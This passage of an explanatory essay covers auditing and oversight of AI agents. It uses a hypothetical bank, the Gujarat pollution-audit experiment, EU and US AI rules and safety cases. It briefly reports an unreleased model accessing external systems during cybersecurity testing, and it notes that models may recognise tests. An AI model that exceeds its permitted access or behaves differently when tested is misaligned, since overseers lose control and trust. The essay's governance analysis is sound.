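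Under such a contract, the AI company can still run automatic checks while it handles a request, but it can no longer reread a conversation after an incident, test a new classifier on old cases, or notice that several innocent-looking requests add up to an attack. Each client can keep logs, but only of its own traffic. Suppose an agent makes a particular error once in ten million changes, and 500 banks each use it for 200,000 changes a month. Together they will have about ten errors a month, but each bank will see one roughly every four years and may treat it as a freak event.

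The banks could agree to report such errors to the vendor with the customers' details removed. This would recover much of the lost information about errors that people notice, but none about the rest.

### What less intrusive observation gives up

Reporting only group totals protects individuals but hides differences between them. If the twelve approvers together open 69% of requests, they may all open about that share, or eight may open every request while four open only 7%. The first case suggests that everyone has too little time, and the second suggests a problem with four people or with the work they receive. The bank could ask someone outside the approvers' chain of management to examine the individual figures and tell managers only which explanation fits.

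Weekly averages also lose the differences between days. If approvers open 96% of requests on the day an auditor visits and 68% on the other four, the weekly average is about 74%. A manager who saw only weekly figures might notice a slightly better week but could not tell that the improvement lasted one day.

Deleting records quickly makes it harder to trace a harm back to its cause. A customer may not notice a diverted pension until the next monthly payment fails to arrive. By then, a bank that deletes reading times after a week cannot tell how long the approver looked at the request. The bank could keep reading times for five weeks and give the payment cycle as its reason. That is longer than Amazon's 31 days, but the Conseil d'État objected to Amazon's failure to justify the period as well as to its length.

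The bank could also keep the labels that a language model gives to customers' messages and delete the messages, but then nobody could correct a bad label. Khan and Kumar K S could improve their classification rules for a coding agent's work only because they still had the transcripts. Keeping a random 1% of transcripts would give the bank 2,000 a month to recheck, enough to test common labels. But if one transcript in 1,000 contains a violation, the monthly sample will include only about two transcripts with violations.

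Deletion also conflicts with a tamper-evident log. In a simple hash chain, each code depends on the full content of an entry, so nobody can verify an entry after its content has gone. The bank can avoid this by building the chain from a hash of the content:

hash of entry n = H(hash of entry n − 1, H(content of entry n, random number))

The organisation keeping the log can later delete an entry's content and random number but keep their inner hash, and the chain will still verify. The random number prevents someone from recovering a short entry by hashing likely guesses. An auditor can confirm that the remaining record is intact, but cannot find out what the deleted entry contained.

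Monitoring the AI agent's actions instead of the approvers' is often the least intrusive choice. The bank can measure how often the agent changes the wrong account without knowing who approved each change. But it then learns nothing about whether the approval rule provides effective human review, which was its purpose. When one person works with an agent all day, monitoring the agent also monitors that person. A coding agent's log, for example, contains its user's prompts, pauses and mistakes.

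Consulting staff gives the bank less freedom to choose its measures and makes its tests less of a surprise. In Germany, a works council (the employees' elected representatives) must agree before an employer introduces technology that can monitor behaviour or performance. Staff may reject a measure that the analyst wants, and those who understand a measure well can game it more easily. But they can also point out errors in it, for example that a preview pane lets them read a request without opening it. The bank can still run unannounced tests if it tells approvers that it plants forged requests but not when.

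Protecting people who report problems can uncover things that no log contains, and it doesn't require continuous surveillance. Since January 2026, California has protected some safety staff at developers of the most advanced AI models if they report catastrophic risks. Reports can't show how often problems occur, because nobody knows how many went unreported. Close monitoring can also discourage people from reporting. The anonymous writer who accused Delve used documents from inside a client company, and a log of who had opened which file might have identified the writer. The bank could bar managers from searching its access logs for the source of a complaint, but that would also make it harder to investigate a real leak of customers' data.

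## How can statements and observations check each other?

The approvers at the hypothetical bank did not break its policy by approving 31% of requests without opening them, because the policy required only that a person approve each change. If it had also required them to open each request first, the same log would have shown 62,000 breaches. Checking a log for breaches therefore requires a written statement of what people should do, preferably one made beforehand.

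Written rules can also cover situations that have not happened yet. For example, a procedure can specify whether staff should delay payments if the bank's AI agent stops working on the day pensions go out, with 9,000 requests waiting. Logs cannot show how staff would respond until that happens.

Some of AI developers' most important rules cover situations that may not have occurred yet. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of 12 companies. Nine set out conditions for halting a model's release, and eight for halting development. A company has to write such conditions before it has a model that meets them, because once it does, it may have a great deal of money at stake in the release.

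A signature has a use as well, because a log can show that a rule failed without showing who had promised to uphold it.

### When past behaviour stops being a guide

Suppose the bank's agent has handled two million changes with few errors, and the bank now lets it release payments too. The agent has never released a payment, so its good record is little evidence of how often it will make mistakes doing so. A more capable model creates a similar problem, because it may be able to do things the previous one could not.

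According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning in August 2026 after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal cybersecurity testing. The company also tightened the isolation of its research systems and began to rewrite safety rules that it considered outdated. Observing the model showed that the old rules were inadequate, but the new rules also have to cover models that nobody has observed yet.

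Smaller changes can make both a certificate and a test record out of date. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) gives the example of a credit advice chatbot that passes its assessment. Three weeks later, its developers rebuild the collection of documents it searches, and the rate of made-up answers rises from 4% to 9%. The model is the same, so the change does not trigger a new assessment under EU law. Paul and Nandy propose software that detects such changes and repeats tests within four hours, with human review also required within 48 hours for more serious changes.

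### The Gujarat experiment

Some of the best evidence on keeping auditors' statements honest comes from pollution control. Since 1996, highly polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm that they chose and paid. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of a different arrangement, conducted with the state's regulator.

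The existing system had strong safeguards on paper. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for an inaccurate report. Yet the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

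The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, around Ahmedabad and Surat, in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose 233 plants for a reformed system and left 240 in the old one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to back-check a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
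- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

A 20% rate is enough to make repeated lying risky. If the engineers choose readings independently, then:

chance of back-checking at least one of k false readings = 1 − 0.8ᵏ

For ten false readings, this is 89%. A plant's emissions vary from day to day, so a single mismatch proves little. The researchers therefore based the bonus on an auditor's average difference across many readings.

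Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent engineers to a sample of plants in the old system, without telling the auditors that this might happen. The table compares the two systems using the study's estimates.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
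| Readings falsely reported as within the limit (the difference) | 28.8% | 5.4% |

These are shares of pollutant readings, not of plants, and each plant had several readings. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

The pattern of the errors suggests that auditors were inventing numbers. For airborne particles, auditors in the old system reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit. The back-checks found only 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. Audit firms that worked in both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants under the reformed rules, so the improvement did not come only from replacing bad auditors with better ones.

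About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the reformed system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. A few very high readings under the old system also account for part of the average reduction. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the reduction was 0.11 standard deviations, although they had reasons to think the high readings were genuine.

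The dirtiest plants probably responded most because the regulator was most likely to penalise them. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was slightly over the pollution limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a plant was over ten times the limit. Accurate reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

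A second experiment supports the same conclusion. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), the team's report to a research funder, gives preliminary results from raising government inspections from two to four a year. Inspectors found more violations, but pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers suggest this was because several steps still separated an inspection from a penalty. A modest benefit remains possible, since the estimated fall in pollution was about 0.1 standard deviations.

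Because the audit reform was a single package, the experiment cannot show which part mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not assign its timing at random. They tentatively estimate the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300. They caution that the effects might weaken after two years, for example if the back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

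### What could carry over to AI auditing

The rules on choosing and paying auditors could carry over fairly directly. A regulator or a group of large customers could collect fees from software vendors, assign the auditors and set a price that covers real testing. This would suit SOC 2 reports, because there are many vendors and audit firms. The Delve allegations, if true, show what can happen when vendors shop for a cheap report.

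Back-checks are harder to apply to AI. In Gujarat, the auditor and the engineers measured the same pollutants with the same technology and compared the results with a numerical limit (150 milligrams per cubic metre for airborne particles). AI auditors have no agreed unit for the adequacy of a safety review or the honesty of a model. Two careful auditors may disagree, and paying them a bonus for agreement would give each a reason to choose the conventional answer, because the other would be likely to choose it too.

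A second person can check some parts of an AI audit, such as whether a safety review took place before the launch, whether the approval log matches the payment system, and whether the same test gives a similar score on the same version of a model. A bonus for accuracy could cover these facts and leave out the auditor's broader judgements. The developer would have to preserve the tested version, because a different score on a newer version would not show that the auditor was wrong.

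Random assignment also achieves little when there are few auditors to choose from. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier laboratories, and few outsiders know how to examine them. The institute suggests that a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent at this scale. An evaluator may also need months to learn a laboratory's systems. Duflo and colleagues recognise a similar problem in financial auditing and suggest assigning auditors for more than a year.

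### What the law requires in December 2026

Many of the detailed record-keeping duties in the EU's AI Act are not yet in force. High-risk AI systems will have to log events automatically, and the companies that supply or use them will have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties. According to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the official text, they will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. The National Law Review notes that the listed uses include credit assessment. According to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities made compliance harder than expected.

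The legal duties on monitoring after sale and on serious incidents probably have little practical effect yet. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable* gives August 2, 2026 as the start date for both. But they concern high-risk systems, and most of the rules that define such systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The amended Act also exempts most systems already on the market by then unless their design later changes significantly.

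The supporting guidance is unfinished too. The European Commission has until September 2027 to publish a template for monitoring plans, and Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, lists the guidance on serious incidents as a draft. The law firm Jones Walker (2025) says the Act requires providers to report such incidents within two to 15 days, depending on type and severity. Probably none of these duties would apply to the hypothetical bank's agent, because changing payout details is not one of the listed high-risk uses.

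The amendment also gave the EU's AI Office strong powers over some systems, including many whose provider also built the underlying model. Its officials can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and order access to an AI system. If a company under investigation offers to change its conduct, the AI Office can make that commitment binding. Inspections can then check the company's conduct against its written commitment, and the AI Office can reopen the case or impose penalties if the company breaks it.

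The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show they meet their duties under the AI Act. According to the code's text as quoted by METR, signatories must define measurable levels of risk for the most capable models, including at least one level that the model has not reached. They also write a safety framework, send the AI Office a report on each model and, with some exceptions, bring in independent evaluators.

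California's SB 53 makes a company's own statement enforceable. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, as quoted by METR. If a developer promises in its framework to run a test before release and then skips it, it may have broken the law. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state and disclose how far outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments, though it need not hire any. According to TensorFeed, the law took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A model that reached similar abilities with less computing power could fall outside the law.

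Making promises enforceable gives companies a reason to promise less. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices align with SB 53 and the EU code. Its separate Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond the law. This may be a sensible way to organise the material, but an outsider has to check which document contains a particular promise. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers externally deployed models, but it covers internally used models only "in some cases".

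New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 and is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours, and it creates a state office to oversee them.

| Rule | Statement | Record | Outside check | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Technical documentation and a monitoring plan | Event logs, performance data, serious incidents | Inspection by authorities; independent assessment before sale for some systems | Logging postponed; practical effect of the other duties doubtful |
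| EU code of practice | Safety framework with measurable risk levels | Model reports and serious incidents | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | Voluntary, in use |
| California SB 53 | Published framework that the developer must follow | Critical safety incidents | No compulsory audit; the state can enforce | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Published framework | Safety incidents | Oversight by a state office; no compulsory independent audit | Not yet in force |

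### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require more outside checks. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he called in June for mandatory testing for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that developers publish regular risk reports and have at least one qualified independent evaluator publish a review of them. Amodei outlined legislation in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that would also put evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training.

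An evaluator on site could ask an engineer why a test is missing from a risk report and examine models that the company uses internally but has not released. Like other outside auditors, they could also repeat tests and check launch records.

The Gujarat experiment suggests an objection to Anthropic's June proposal, under which the developer hires its own evaluator. Gujarat's plants hired their own auditors, and neither certification nor a limit on consecutive audits kept the reports honest. Anthropic also wants governments and industry to set standards for evaluators and ensure they have funding. A common fund would help more if someone other than the developer also chose the evaluator. OpenAI supports some of the same groundwork and has backed California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors.

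Evaluators also need enough staff and the power to act. The Institute for Security and Technology makes this point about a different plan, which would require a US government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to evaluate models before release. The centre could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. Amodei's plan would let the government block training, but an understaffed evaluator might still miss the evidence that would justify doing so.

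The November plan also faces political opposition. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture". The concern is that established companies may favour rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. Lawmakers could reduce this burden by covering only the largest developers, but they might then miss a small company with a dangerous model.

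### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had introduced safety cases. It also said it requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

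At the bank, the main claim might be that no more than five fraudulent changes a month cost a customer money. Suppose thieves submit 200 fraudulent requests a month, approvers stop 90% of them, and a later check catches 80% of the rest before any money leaves:

frauds that succeed = 200 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 4

The safety case shows what the bank has to measure. The bank can test both percentages by planting frauds. Planted frauds can also test the easily overlooked assumption that the later check works just as well on forgeries that have already fooled an approver. If the later check catches none of those, 20 frauds will succeed.

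OpenAI says in its announcement that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. An on-site evaluator could test this claim in a similar way, by ordering a halt without warning and timing how long the output takes to stop.

The main danger is that a safety case becomes a very long attestation. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, and that people widely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. An AI developer writes its own safety case and selects the evidence, so reviewers need time to look for evidence against the developer's argument. Claims about a model's behaviour are especially hard to support if the model can recognise tests.

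### A combined check for the bank

The bank should first replace its rule with one that staff can follow. Its approvers have time to review only the riskiest quarter of changes, so software and random sampling have to cover the rest. Paul and Nandy propose a similar division, in which a person must approve irreversible actions and staff review only a sample of some others.

The new policy requires approvers to open the customer's request and the identity check before they approve a high-risk change. As suggested earlier, it allows at most 5% of these requests to go unopened and requires that at least 80% of planted frauds be stopped. It also names the person who will restrict the agent's work if the bank misses either target.

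Someone outside the operations department then compares the payment system with the approval log and counts the unopened requests. An independent firm repeats a random 20% of the bank's checks. The board's audit committee chooses the firm and pays it a fixed fee, so the head of operations cannot replace it with a more lenient one. If the bank keeps reading times for only five weeks, the firm has to do its checks every month.

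The bank also plants 100 forged requests each quarter. If approvers really stop 80% of such forgeries, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100), or four percentage points, so most quarterly results will fall between 72% and 88%. A result of 78% justifies a closer look but doesn't prove that approvers have become worse.

Disagreements between the sources tell the bank where to look:

| What the bank finds | What it should investigate |
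|---|---|
| The payment system has more high-risk changes than the log has approvals | Changes that bypassed the approval software |
| Approvers open nearly every request but miss planted frauds | Gaming, lack of time, or forgeries too good to spot |
| The independent firm disagrees with the bank's own checks | Careless or dishonest checking, or an unclear definition |
| Every target is met but customers still lose money | Frauds unlike the planted ones, or a rule that does not prevent the harm |

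The head of operations still signs an attestation, but it now contains the month's figures, the known exceptions and what the bank did about them. The independent firm sends its results to the board separately, so the board can compare them with the attestation.

When the vendor replaces the model, or the bank gives the agent new powers, the old figures no longer support the attestation. For the first month, the bank could let the new version handle only a tenth of changes, or 20,000, and have a person review each one. About 5,000 would need a review anyway. Reviewing the other 15,000 at two minutes each would take 500 hours, so the bank would need roughly four more approvers for the month.
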